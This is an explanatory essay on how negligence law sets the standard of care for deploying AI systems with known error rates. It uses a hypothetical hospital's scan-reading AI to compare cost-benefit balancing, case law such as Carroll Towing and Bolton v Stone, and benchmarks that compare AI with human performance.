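# The standard of care for deploying an AI system known to make errors

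## What negligence law asks when a machine is known to make mistakes

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of a person in given circumstances, and conduct that falls below it is a breach. Every AI system in use gets some cases wrong, and the organisations that use one often know its rough error rate before they start. Testing may show a hospital that its scan-reading program misses one tumour in twenty, but not which patients' tumours it will miss. When the program does miss one, the patient's lawyers will argue that the hospital knew this would happen. The hospital will answer that it knew only the error rate, and that doctors miss tumours too.

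Lawyers disagree about how to judge such a hospital. Some weigh the cost of an extra precaution against the harm it would prevent. Others compare the system with human performance, with ordinary practice in the field, or with the best that technology allowed at the time. Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. The law of armed conflict, which governs how armies may fight, requires attackers to take every feasible precaution.

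### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A patient who sues in negligence has to prove four elements, each on the balance of probabilities: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

There is rarely any doubt that a doctor owes a patient a duty of care. Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a Legal Statement on how English law treats accidental harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. In one of the statement's examples, a radiologist owes the patient a duty whether she reads a scan with software or with the naked eye, according to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

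Negligence requires damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence. By the same rule, a hospital that uses a bad program for a year without hurting anyone owes nothing in tort.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote. The first requirement can be hard to prove with AI. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, points out that a patient must show what would probably have happened with careful treatment, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly.

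A known error rate bears mostly on breach, for reasons Selbst (2020) gives in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*. Selbst notes that most uses of AI, such as those in hiring and lending, lie outside traditional tort law. In fields where negligence does apply, such as medicine, driving and investment advice, people already owed duties of care before AI tools arrived. The tools change how people make decisions, and so what counts as deciding carefully.

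### The reasonable person and the foreseeable error

Courts measure breach against what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. The test is objective. Choi notes that the law holds racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers to the same standard on the road, and he would hold an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models to what a reasonably prudent modeller knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but modellers would not have to adopt research that practitioners do not yet use. The test also takes account of circumstances. Clyde & Co quote the Legal Statement, which describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

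A reasonable person guards only against harm that she can foresee, and scholars disagree about how this applies to AI. Selbst starts from the premise that breach makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. Many decision support systems (software that recommends, while a person formally decides) look for patterns that people cannot see, so their users often cannot tell a wrong output from a right one when they make the decision. In those cases, he reasons, more care would not have helped, so the user is not liable. Selbst worries that AI could reduce total injuries while leaving the people it does injure with nobody to sue. He makes an exception for machine vision in cars, because anyone watching can see that a car has failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing. Scan reading falls somewhere between, because a radiologist can look at the image again but may miss the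 same faint shadow the system missed.

Mark Geistfeld, a torts professor at New York University, takes a more relaxed view in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a May 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor podcast interview. He says a company that releases a system needs to foresee general patterns of performance, and its safety obligations follow from those general categories of risk even if it cannot predict individual cases. Choi similarly says of remoteness that the precise manner of an injury does not matter if its general nature was foreseeable.

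The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people at different times. Selbst's argument is strongest for a radiologist reading a single scan. It is much weaker for the hospital managers who chose the program a year earlier and had seen its test results, because they could foresee with near certainty that some patients would go undiagnosed. English law can take this earlier decision into account. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, a guide to the Legal Statement, the barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) writes that a court looking for breach will often have to examine which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. When an organisation knows its system's error rate, then, foreseeability is mostly settled, and the main question is what the organisation should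 have done about the errors it foresaw.

A reckless person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, so knowing about a risk is not enough by itself. Surgeons know the death rates of their operations, but they are not reckless for operating because the operation is usually worth the risk. Negligence does not require awareness of the risk, so a hospital can be negligent for failing to ask its supplier for an error rate.

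Strict liability, unlike negligence, makes the defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careful. English law applies it to AI only narrowly. A&O Shearman note that the main statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, will generally cover AI inside a physical product, such as a self-driving car, but not standalone software.

### What "known to err" can mean

People may mean different things when they say a system is known to make mistakes, and a careful deployer would respond differently to each.

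Sometimes the deployer knows only an overall error rate. For example, tests may show that a program misses 5 per cent of tumours, and the missed ones have nothing visible in common. Geistfeld compares AI systems in this respect to medicines, since a drug may cause a side effect in 3 per cent of patients although no one can say which ones. The hospital cannot pick out the dangerous scans for special care, so any precaution against these errors has to cover every scan. It can pay for a second reading of them all, buy a better program or go without one.

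In other cases the deployer knows of identifiable conditions in which the system does badly. Geistfeld's example is a diagnostic model whose developer trained it only on data from white men. It will detect their tumours well but perform poorly on everyone else, which he calls an easily foreseeable result of poor training data. A hospital that knows this can take cheap, targeted precautions, such as not using the program on the patients it serves poorly or sending their scans to a doctor first. If it does neither, it will find that harder to explain.

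A hospital that asks its supplier only for an overall error rate will not learn from it whether the program makes more errors with some groups of patients than with others. If a program misses tumours in 50 of 1,000 patients who have one, its overall miss rate is 5 per cent. But the rate could be 3 per cent among 900 of those patients (27 missed) and 23 per cent among the other 100 (23 missed).

An error is known in the weakest sense when people suspect it but nobody has measured it. Radiologists may suspect, for example, that the program does worse on images from an older scanner, and the obvious precaution is to count its errors. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's view that failing to carry out proper checks on an AI system is likely to be a breach, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. When software has developed its behaviour through machine learning and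 even its developers did not know how it would come to work, Mandagere expects courts to look at the data that went into it and how its makers tested the outputs. He adds that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

The test is objective, so liability depends on what a deployer should have known as well as what it knew. A deployer therefore gains little by choosing not to measure its system's errors.

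### Developers, deployers and users

The developer builds or trains the AI system. The deployer, here the hospital, puts it into use on real cases. The user, here the radiologist, works with its output. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and two companies often share the developer's role, with one training a general-purpose foundation model and the other building a medical application on top of it.

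Geistfeld proposes assigning duties according to what each party can control. He describes AI systems as a stack of layers, with the foundation model at the bottom. Only that model's developer chooses the data that trained it, so the developer has to bear the main responsibility for unrepresentative data. A company higher up that trains the model further, for example on medical images, has its own duty to choose those images well. Monitoring the system in use tends to fall to parties in the upper layers, because a developer that only builds the model may never see how a hospital runs it. On this approach, saying that "AI companies" must monitor or test is too vague, because each obligation has to attach to a party that could carry it out.

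The Legal Statement reaches a similar result for England, but through the duty of care. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the developer of a scan-reading application may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that would cause harm. A foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses of its model that it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* highlights the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

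Unusually, an English hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. A&O Shearman take the Legal Statement to mean that a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in a bought diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Clyde & Co agree that the trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. They also describe a harder case, in which the clinician was reasonable to use the AI but its output was wrong. The defence will then argue that nobody breached a duty, and the patient may have to pursue the developer or supplier. It is not obvious which description fits a program that performs exactly as well as it did in testing. If the supplier said that it would miss 5 per cent of tumours and it does, a missed tumour is an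 error, but perhaps not a fault in the tool.

### How little law there is

Mandagere says that very few cases on harm from AI have reached the courts in England. The Legal Statement is expert opinion and sets no binding rules, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

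In the United States, the main attempt at a general account is the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, best known for its Restatements, which set out the rules that courts have developed case by case. Its Council approved the AI project in October 2024, and Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School are drafting it as its reporters. They are writing "principles" rather than a Restatement because, in Geistfeld's words, there is "just very little law at this point to restate", so they are applying existing tort doctrine to the new facts. The project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

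The American Law Institute's project is at an early stage. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the opening sections apply common-law tort principles to AI models and systems, then require reasonable care of anyone who distributes, provides or releases one. The reporters' first attempt to define when AI counts as a product and when it counts as a service got a lukewarm reception, and they rewrote it. The latest dated step the Institute has announced is an online meeting of the project's advisers and interested members on the current draft, scheduled for June 26, 2026. A draft then goes to the Council and afterwards to the full membership for a vote. As of early December 2026, only members and project participants can read the drafts. Geistfeld expects the full project to take a decade, but he expects courts to cite preliminary versions well before then.

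Even if the reporters finish the first part, it might not settle much for hospitals. That part deals with providers of AI, mainly commercial ones. The reporters have left for a second part those who injure someone else through their own use of a system. A hospital that runs purchased software on its patients' scans probably belongs in that second group.

### An invented hospital group

With so few decided cases, the competing standards are easiest to compare on a single set of numbers. Suppose that a hospital group buys an AI system to read its scans. The supplier is the developer, the group is the deployer, and the group's radiologists are the users. The group knows these figures before the year begins:

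| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Scans the AI reads in a year | 100,000 |
| Scans that show serious disease | 1,000 |
| Diseased scans the AI misses | 50 |
| Diseased scans radiologists would miss if they worked alone | 100 |
| Average cost to patients of each miss | 40,000 |
| Cost of a second, human reading, per scan | 20 |

The costs can be in any currency, as long as they all use the same one. A miss is a false negative, a case the system should have flagged but did not. The figures leave out false positives, healthy patients the system flags by mistake. The AI's known error rate is 5 per cent of ill patients, or 0.05 per cent of all scans. Nobody in the group can tell in advance which 50 patients the AI will miss.

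## The view that care means weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk

The hospital group could prevent some of its 50 yearly misses by paying radiologists to read scans a second time. On one view of negligence, it must do so whenever the second readings cost less than the harm they would prevent. The best-known statement of this view comes from a dispute over a sunken barge.

### The barge and the formula

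On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving another barge nearby, and soon afterwards the lines gave way. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the barge, and the barge sank. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

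The barge's owner sought compensation from the companies responsible for the tug. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. He let the owner recover in full for the collision damage, which the bargee could not have prevented. But he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because the bargee should have been aboard to call for help.

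Hand explained that a barge owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand offered the formula tentatively and put no figures into it. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour in January, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had an excuse. He reasoned that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night.

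The Hand formula follows from comparing total costs. Suppose that a precaution costs B and lowers the probability of an accident from P₀ to P₁, and that an accident would cost L. Without the precaution the expected cost is P₀L, and with it the expected cost is B + P₁L. The precaution is worth taking if B + P₁L is less than P₀L, which rearranges to:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

The P in the short version is therefore the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident, which may be much smaller than the probability itself. Some precautions reduce the size of the harm instead. For example, a bargee aboard the *Anna C* could have stopped her sinking, though he would not have stopped her breaking loose. In every case the comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected harm it prevents.

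The formula tests one omitted precaution at a time. The expected harm from the hospital group's AI is 2,000,000 a year (50 misses at 40,000 each), but that total does not make the group negligent. A patient has to identify a precaution the group should have taken but did not. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) traces how English courts gradually came to expect this of claimants, except where the accident itself suggests carelessness. The omitted precaution can be stopping the activity. English judges have considered whether an employer should have temporarily shut a factory, and they weigh closure as they would any other measure.

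### Which scans to read again

Suppose the AI gives each scan a confidence score. If radiologists reread the 10,000 scans with the lowest scores, they will catch 20 of the 50 misses. Rereading the other 90,000 as well will catch 15 more.

| | No rereading | Least confident 10,000 | All 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rereading | 0 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Misses that remain | 50 | 30 | 15 |
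| Harm from those misses | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 600,000 |
| Total cost | 2,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 2,600,000 |

The targeted rereading costs 200,000 and prevents harm worth 800,000, so the group would be negligent to omit it. Rereading the rest costs a further 1,800,000 and prevents harm worth 600,000, so the formula does not require it. Thirty misses remain even if the group meets the formula's requirements, and negligence law does not compensate the patients who suffer these residual errors.

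The same result holds for a single scan. A rereading costs 20 and a miss costs 40,000, so a rereading is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching a miss. That chance is 1 in 500 for the lowest-confidence scans and averages 1 in 6,000 for the rest.

That last figure is an average, and a claimant's lawyer would break it down. Suppose the next 10,000 scans in order of confidence contain six misses that a radiologist would catch. Rereading those scans would cost 200,000 and save 240,000, so the group should have reread them too. It should stop only when rereading the next batch would cost more than it saves, and a group that chose 10,000 because it is a round number may have stopped too early.

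The choice of precaution also determines which patients can win. If the group rereads nothing, a patient must show that the targeted rereading would have caught her tumour. To do this, she needs the AI's confidence score for her scan and evidence that a second reader would probably have seen the tumour. If her scan was one of the 90,000 on which the AI was confident, she loses on causation even though the group was careless.

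A claimant might argue that the group should have reread everything. Doing so would cost 2,000,000 and prevent harm worth 1,400,000, so this broader claim fails on the Hand formula, although the narrower one succeeds. A narrower claim also succeeded where broader ones failed in *Christmas v General Cleaning Contractors*, which the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided in 1952. A window cleaner fell from a sill when a loose sash closed on his fingers. Gilles recounts that Lord Reid was not persuaded that employers could generally use ladders or fix safety hooks to every building. He still found the employer negligent, because the cleaner could have tested whether the sash was loose and wedged it.

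### One scan or all of them

After a patient has died, her family can say that the group let her die to save 20, the price of one more reading. That is unfair to the group, which would have had to reread thousands of other scans for the same reason.

The English Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner because of a weakness in the rock that no inspection would have found. A statute required the Board to make roads secure so far as "reasonably practicable". The miner's widow argued that the Board should have lined the road with timber. The Board replied that it would then have to line every road in every mine, since any of them might have the same weakness.

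As Gilles shows, the three judges disagreed about what to count. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where the miner died, which was 400 yards long and already half lined. Lord Justice Asquith thought the owner had to make the calculation before the accident, and for all its roads together because nobody could locate the weak spots. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the one road but would have let the Board show that it was securing its mines in a planned order of priority. The Board lost because it had produced no proper evidence of the costs under any of these approaches.

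Asquith's approach fits the hospital group's situation better than Singleton's, because the AI system's errors are hidden in the same way. Under that approach, the group still could not justify ignoring the confidence scores, which show roughly where errors are more likely. The widow's lawyers also argued that if a court counts the cost of securing every road, it must count all the miners who walk along them. Likewise, the benefits in the scan example have to include every patient whom the rereading would help, not only the one who sued.

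*Edwards* differs from *Carroll Towing* on how much an owner must spend. Asquith said the Board could escape liability only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. The Hand formula does not require a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves, but Asquith's test does. Rereading the remaining 90,000 scans costs three times what it saves. Asquith named no ratio, and a judge could reasonably doubt whether three to one is a gross disproportion when lives are at stake.

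*Edwards* concerned a statute, and ordinary negligence cases are less consistent. Some judges speak of disproportion, while others describe the factors and reach a result. If Gilles had to choose one formulation, he would say that people must take precautions whose costs are not disproportionate to their benefits. He doubts that the choice of formulation matters much in practice, because judges weigh the factors by impression. It could matter more where a deployer has measured its error rate, because the court can then see how far the cost exceeds the benefit.

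### How courts weigh each factor

American law still uses Hand's three variables without adopting his inequality. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an open casebook, reprints section 3 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a person is negligent if she does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The "primary factors" are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk. The word "primary" leaves room for other factors, and the section does not require a court to multiply likelihood by severity.

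English judges arrived at similar factors in a series of accident cases. The leading case on the likelihood of harm is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman hit a ball over the fence of a cricket ground and struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road nearly 100 yards away. About six balls had reached the road in 38 years, and none had hurt anyone. The House of Lords ruled for the club. Three of the five judges thought an injury too unlikely for a reasonable person to anticipate. Lord Radcliffe thought it foreseeable, but so improbable that a reasonable club would not have raised its fence or given up the ground. The case is still good law, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020.

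An error rate of only 1 missed tumour in 2,000 scans would not help a hospital group much under *Bolton*, because the group still expects 50 injuries every year. The cricket club in that case could expect to go decades without hurting anyone.

A person needs a reason to ignore even a very small risk. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's engineers carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and two days later it caught fire and damaged other ships. Furnace oil on water is hard to ignite, so the chance of a fire was slight. The Privy Council, the London court that heard the Australian appeal, still found the ship's charterer negligent. In the judgment, which Gilles analyses at length, Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. The charterer had no such reason, because spilling the oil was unlawful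 and lost the charterer money. Similarly, if a supplier offers the hospital group a free update that would catch one more tumour a year, the group cannot justify failing to install it on the ground that such a miss is rare.

The severity of a possible injury counts separately from its likelihood. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a garage mechanic who had only one good eye was working without goggles when a chip of metal blinded him. The Court of Appeal thought his disability irrelevant because it did not make an accident more likely. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed on that point, though two would have cleared the employer anyway because the risk was so small. The hospital group may therefore have to reread some patients' scans and not others'. Outside the least confident group, a rereading has a 1 in 6,000 chance of catching a miss, so it is worth its cost of 20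 if a miss would do the patient more than 120,000 of harm. A young patient with a fast-growing cancer might qualify.

Defendants must also consider unusually vulnerable people. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had laid a long-handled hammer across the pavement to guard a trench, and a blind man missed it with his stick, fell and lost nearly all his hearing. The Board argued that it had to protect only sighted pedestrians. Gilles recounts that the House of Lords rejected this because many blind people walked alone in London and a light fence two feet high would have warned them. Lord Reid saw no need for precautions as elaborate as padded lamp posts. A hospital that knows its program does worse with some patients is in much the same position as the Board, if it can protect them cheaply.

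### What using the AI is worth

Besides costing money, precautions may interfere with something useful. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), Asquith observed that limiting all trains to five miles an hour would reduce accidents but slow national life intolerably. *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954) involved an emergency. According to e-lawresources' *Watt v Hertfordshire*, a woman was trapped under a lorry a few hundred yards from a fire station, and the vehicle that normally carried the heavy jack was unavailable. The firemen put the jack on an ordinary truck and held it in place by hand. When the truck braked, the jack fell on one fireman's leg. The Court of Appeal found no breach.

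An AI system's benefits count in the same way when a claimant argues that the deployer should not have used it at all. Without the AI, the hospital group's radiologists would miss 100 tumours instead of 50, so withdrawing it as a precaution would cause extra harm of 2,000,000, even before the group paid anyone to do the reading.

But those benefits do not excuse the group for omitting the targeted rereading, because it can reread 10,000 scans and keep the AI, losing only the 200,000. Under the Hand formula, a benefit counts against a precaution only if the precaution would reduce it, so saving 50 patients a year does not earn a system any tolerance for its faults. Likewise, if the firemen's truck had had a strap, the emergency would not have excused them for leaving it undone.

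The table omits some costs of rereading. A second reader will sometimes flag a healthy patient, who then undergoes needless tests. If the targeted rereading produces 100 false positives and each costs 1,000, B rises from 200,000 to 300,000, still well below 800,000. With 600 false positives, the two sides would be equal.

Many of an AI system's benefits go to people who never pay its developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees it as an advantage of negligence that courts can consider these benefits. In his example, a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis makes a plausible but wrong suggestion, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay in every such case, careful or not, might stop offering diagnosis, even though the tool saves lives overall. The economist Steven Shavell and others reply that governments should subsidise socially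 useful activities instead of easing the liability rules. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by suppressing the answers that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would need more expertise than a legislature is likely to have.

His argument depends on the benefits being real, and developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. A hospital that has compared its AI's missed diagnoses with its radiologists' can prove what patients would lose if it stopped using the AI. A company that predicts great advances in medicine cannot yet prove those benefits, so a court would have good reason to give its prediction less weight.

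### When the numbers are uncertain

Deployers seldom know as much as the hospital group does. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that both sides of the Hand formula are unclear for a neural network. Its failures are hard to predict, so P is uncertain. If the AI detects patterns people cannot see, a doctor cannot check them, and the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". Courts may then reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody was careless.

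The remark about infinity misplaces the difficulty. A doctor can look at a scan again at little cost, but if she cannot see the tumour, the second look removes no risk, so neither the formula nor Selbst's argument about users requires it. Other precautions, such as testing the program on the hospital's own patients before using it, may work better, and the cost of each must be weighed separately against the risk it removes.

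Uncertainty about P often does not affect the decision. The targeted rereading is worth its cost if it catches more than 5 misses, so the group should do it even if its estimate of 20 is far too high. Rereading the other scans would have to catch more than 45, which could happen only if the AI missed over three times as many tumours as the tests showed, assuming that radiologists caught the same proportion of them. A deployer that is unsure of its error rate can therefore first work out how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. If a plausible error would change it, further testing may be worth the cost.

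Htin suggests two ways to measure the risk better. Deployers could report failures to a central database, as drug companies report side effects, and a failure reported often enough would become foreseeable to everyone. Insurers could also price the risk. Htin writes that a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the firm's insurance premium, but the cost should be compared with the reduction in the premium. A hospital that pays 1,000,000 for insurance should not spend 200,000 on a measure that lowers the premium by only 50,000, unless the measure also prevents harm that the insurance does not cover.

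The size of the loss is harder to estimate because death from an undiagnosed cancer has no market price. But courts put money values on death and pain when they award damages, and the decision may be the same across a wide range of values. The targeted rereading is worth its cost if the average miss does more than 10,000 of harm, and few people would value the harm from missing a serious disease at less than that.

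Rereading every scan, however, becomes compulsory only once the average harm exceeds 120,000, and many people would put the average far above that if a large share of the missed patients die. The hospital group's conclusion that it may stop at 10,000 scans depends on its assumption that the average is 40,000. The objection that some losses cannot be measured is therefore weak when a precaution is cheap, but strong when someone uses the formula to justify leaving out an expensive one.

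### Whether savings can justify a risk to someone else

The Hand formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of whom they fall on. The legal scholars Richard Wright and Ernest Weinrib reject it as an account of negligence law, which they think rests on corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs another must put it right. On a rights-based view of this kind, someone who exposes another person to a serious risk cannot defend himself by showing that the precaution would have cost him more than she lost, because he would be justifying her injury by his own savings.

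Both scholars draw heavily on English cases, especially Lord Reid's judgments. In *Bolton* he agreed that the club should win, but only because the risk was extremely small. He thought it wrong to consider how difficult a precaution would be, and said that a club should not play at a ground if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk to people outside. Gilles agrees with Wright and Weinrib that Reid meant what he wrote, and that he tried to preserve the same rule for substantial risks in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*.

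But Gilles finds that the rule did not take hold. In the fifteen years between those two cases, the House of Lords endorsed balancing six times, and Reid used it in all six. Gilles found no later English case in which a judge relied on *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* for the stricter rule. He also doubts that the stricter rule could work. Even careful driving creates a more than tiny risk to other people, so on Reid's approach nobody should drive. Counting only the risk each driver poses to any one pedestrian does not solve the problem, because the risk to Stone, counted the same way, was negligible too.

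These are good reasons to think that English courts do weigh cost against risk, but they do not show that doing so is fair. Fairness depends partly on who is at risk. Stone gained nothing from the cricket, whereas the hospital group's patients mostly face the AI's errors in exchange for a better chance of diagnosis. Most of them would accept that exchange before knowing whose tumour the AI will miss. It also matters who keeps the 1,800,000 the group saves by not rereading every scan. A public hospital might spend it on treating other patients, while a private one might pay it to shareholders, and the Hand formula gives the same result for both.

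The objection has more force if the AI makes some patients worse off. Suppose that the AI's 50 misses are split as in the earlier example, with 27 among 900 ill patients in the majority and 23 among 100 in the minority, and that radiologists would miss one in ten of each. Switching to the AI then prevents 63 misses in the majority but adds 13 in the minority. If the minority accounts for 10,000 scans, radiologists could read those scans instead for 200,000 and prevent harm worth 520,000, so the formula would require the group to do so. If the same protection cost 600,000, the formula would allow the group to leave these patients worse off than before because other people gained more, which is the kind of trade that is wrong on a rights-based view.

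Ramakrishnan shares some of this concern and thinks justice between the injurer and the injured is central to tort law. But he argues that a liability rule can also be objectionable on a rights-based view if it deprives other people of tools that would protect them. This is a good reason to use the AI for the 63 patients who gain, but a weaker reason to use it for the 13 who lose, since the group could pay radiologists to read the minority's scans and still use the AI for everyone else.

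### Whether judges and juries reason this way

There is limited evidence for Htin's claim that courts often rely on the Hand formula. Juries decide most American negligence trials. Gilles points out that jurors usually receive only a general instruction to ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and that they return a verdict without giving reasons. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether they weighed the cost of a precaution against the risk.

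English judges almost always decide negligence cases without a jury and explain their decisions, so Gilles studied the leading English cases from the 1930s to the mid-1960s and looked at what followed. He found that judges routinely weigh costs against risks in workplace cases and sometimes do so in others. They do this by impression, without arithmetic. A typical judge describes the risk as small but serious and the precaution as costly but not exorbitant, then concludes that the employer should have taken it. A judgment for the employer may use almost the same words. Gilles relied mostly on well-known appeals, however, and written reasons may not reveal what persuaded a judge.

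Judges can also reach the same result by different methods. In a 1955 case against Carmarthenshire's education authority, a small boy wandered out of his nursery school into the road, and a driver died. Lord Reid weighed the danger against how easily the school could have fastened its gate. Lord Goddard asked how a careful parent would have behaved and decided that the teacher had done nothing wrong. But he inferred from the boy's presence in the road that the authority had been negligent in some other way.

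An English judge would therefore probably treat the hospital group's table as useful evidence without feeling bound by its totals. The targeted rereading costs so little for what it achieves that a court using almost any method would condemn the group for omitting it. The decision not to reread the other 90,000 scans is more open to challenge. A judge might accept a disproportion of three to one, but an American jury might punish the group for making the calculation at all.

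## The view that the system should be compared with people and with other systems

To weigh costs against risks, a court has to know what each omitted precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Some scholars would ask the simpler question of whether the AI causes more harm than people or other systems doing the same job. A court would then need only error rates, but it would have to decide which people or systems to compare the AI with.

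### A combined average

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI is negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all the people and machines that do the same kind of work. He argues that comparing an AI only with reasonable people would set the bar too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks, and that there are often too few other AI systems to provide a baseline on their own.

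Suppose that radiologists across the country read 80 per cent of scans and miss 10 per cent of tumours, while AI systems read the other 20 per cent and miss 5 per cent. The combined average is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%

The hospital group's system misses 5 per cent, so it passes easily. Some years later, radiologists read only 10 per cent of scans and still miss 10 per cent of tumours. AI systems read the rest and miss 4 per cent on average. The combined average is now:

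0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%

The group's system now fails the test, although it works as well as before. When other AI systems average 4 per cent, it fails once machines read more than five-sixths of all scans. Diamantis considers this rising standard an advantage. He also thinks the test gives companies a reason to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others.

That second claim is only roughly true, because a system's effect on safety depends on what it replaces. When the average miss rate is 9 per cent, a system that misses 8 per cent of tumours passes, but a hospital that switches to it from a system that misses 5 per cent will miss more tumours. When the average is 4.6 per cent, a system that misses 5 per cent fails, even though it would halve the misses at a hospital where radiologists still read every scan.

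The standard may also stop rising if one company dominates the market. An AI beats an average that includes its own results only if it beats the average of everyone else. If a single system reads all the scans that people do not, the average of everyone else is just the human average. The system then meets the standard as long as it does better than the average person, however much its maker could still improve it.

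The test's result can also depend on whether it counts injuries or measures harm. Diamantis's abstract refers to how often an AI causes injury, but *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes a version from the article that uses "the weighted average of harm". Suppose an AI misses 50 fast-growing tumours, with harm valued at 40,000 each, where radiologists would have missed 100 slow-growing ones, with harm valued at 15,000 each. The AI causes half as many injuries but more harm (2,000,000 against 1,500,000). Measuring harm is closer to what patients care about, but the court then has to put a value on each kind of injury.

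In a 2024 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis explained that a company would pay for the accidents its AI causes if the AI does worse than the baseline, and for none of them if it does better. When asked, he confirmed that this would hold even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. Dickinson describes the test as a middle ground between negligence and strict liability because nobody has to inspect the AI's inner workings, but any one defendant would still pay for all of its AI's accidents or none. If the same rule applied to deployers and the average were 4.6 per cent, a hospital group with 1,000 ill patients would pay nothing for 45 misses and 1,880,000 for 47. Under ordinary negligence law, a careless group pays only for the misses that its carelessness caused.

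### Careful people, ordinary people and reasonable computers

Negligence law has traditionally compared defendants with a careful person, who may do much better than the average person. Suppose radiologists miss 7 per cent of tumours in the three-quarters of scans they read attentively, and 19 per cent in the quarter they read when tired or rushed. Their average is 10 per cent. An AI that misses 8 per cent beats that average but does worse than an attentive radiologist.

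The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter benchmark. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who would count in Diamantis's average. The Act uses the standard to decide which vehicles may drive themselves on British roads. It does not make the standard the test for negligence, though a judge could use it that way.

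Geistfeld would hold some AI systems to the human standard. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that many AI agents are meant to save labour rather than improve safety, and that people who deal with them, for example in an online financial transaction, need to predict their behaviour. A court could ask whether the agent behaved as a reasonable person would have, without examining how it works, just as courts judge people without examining their thought processes. Geistfeld offered this only as a first approximation. The human standard suits a financial agent better than a scan reader, which hospitals buy because it finds tumours that people miss. If the group's AI had to do only as well as a radiologist, the group could let its miss rate double from 5 to 10 per cent and still meet the standard.

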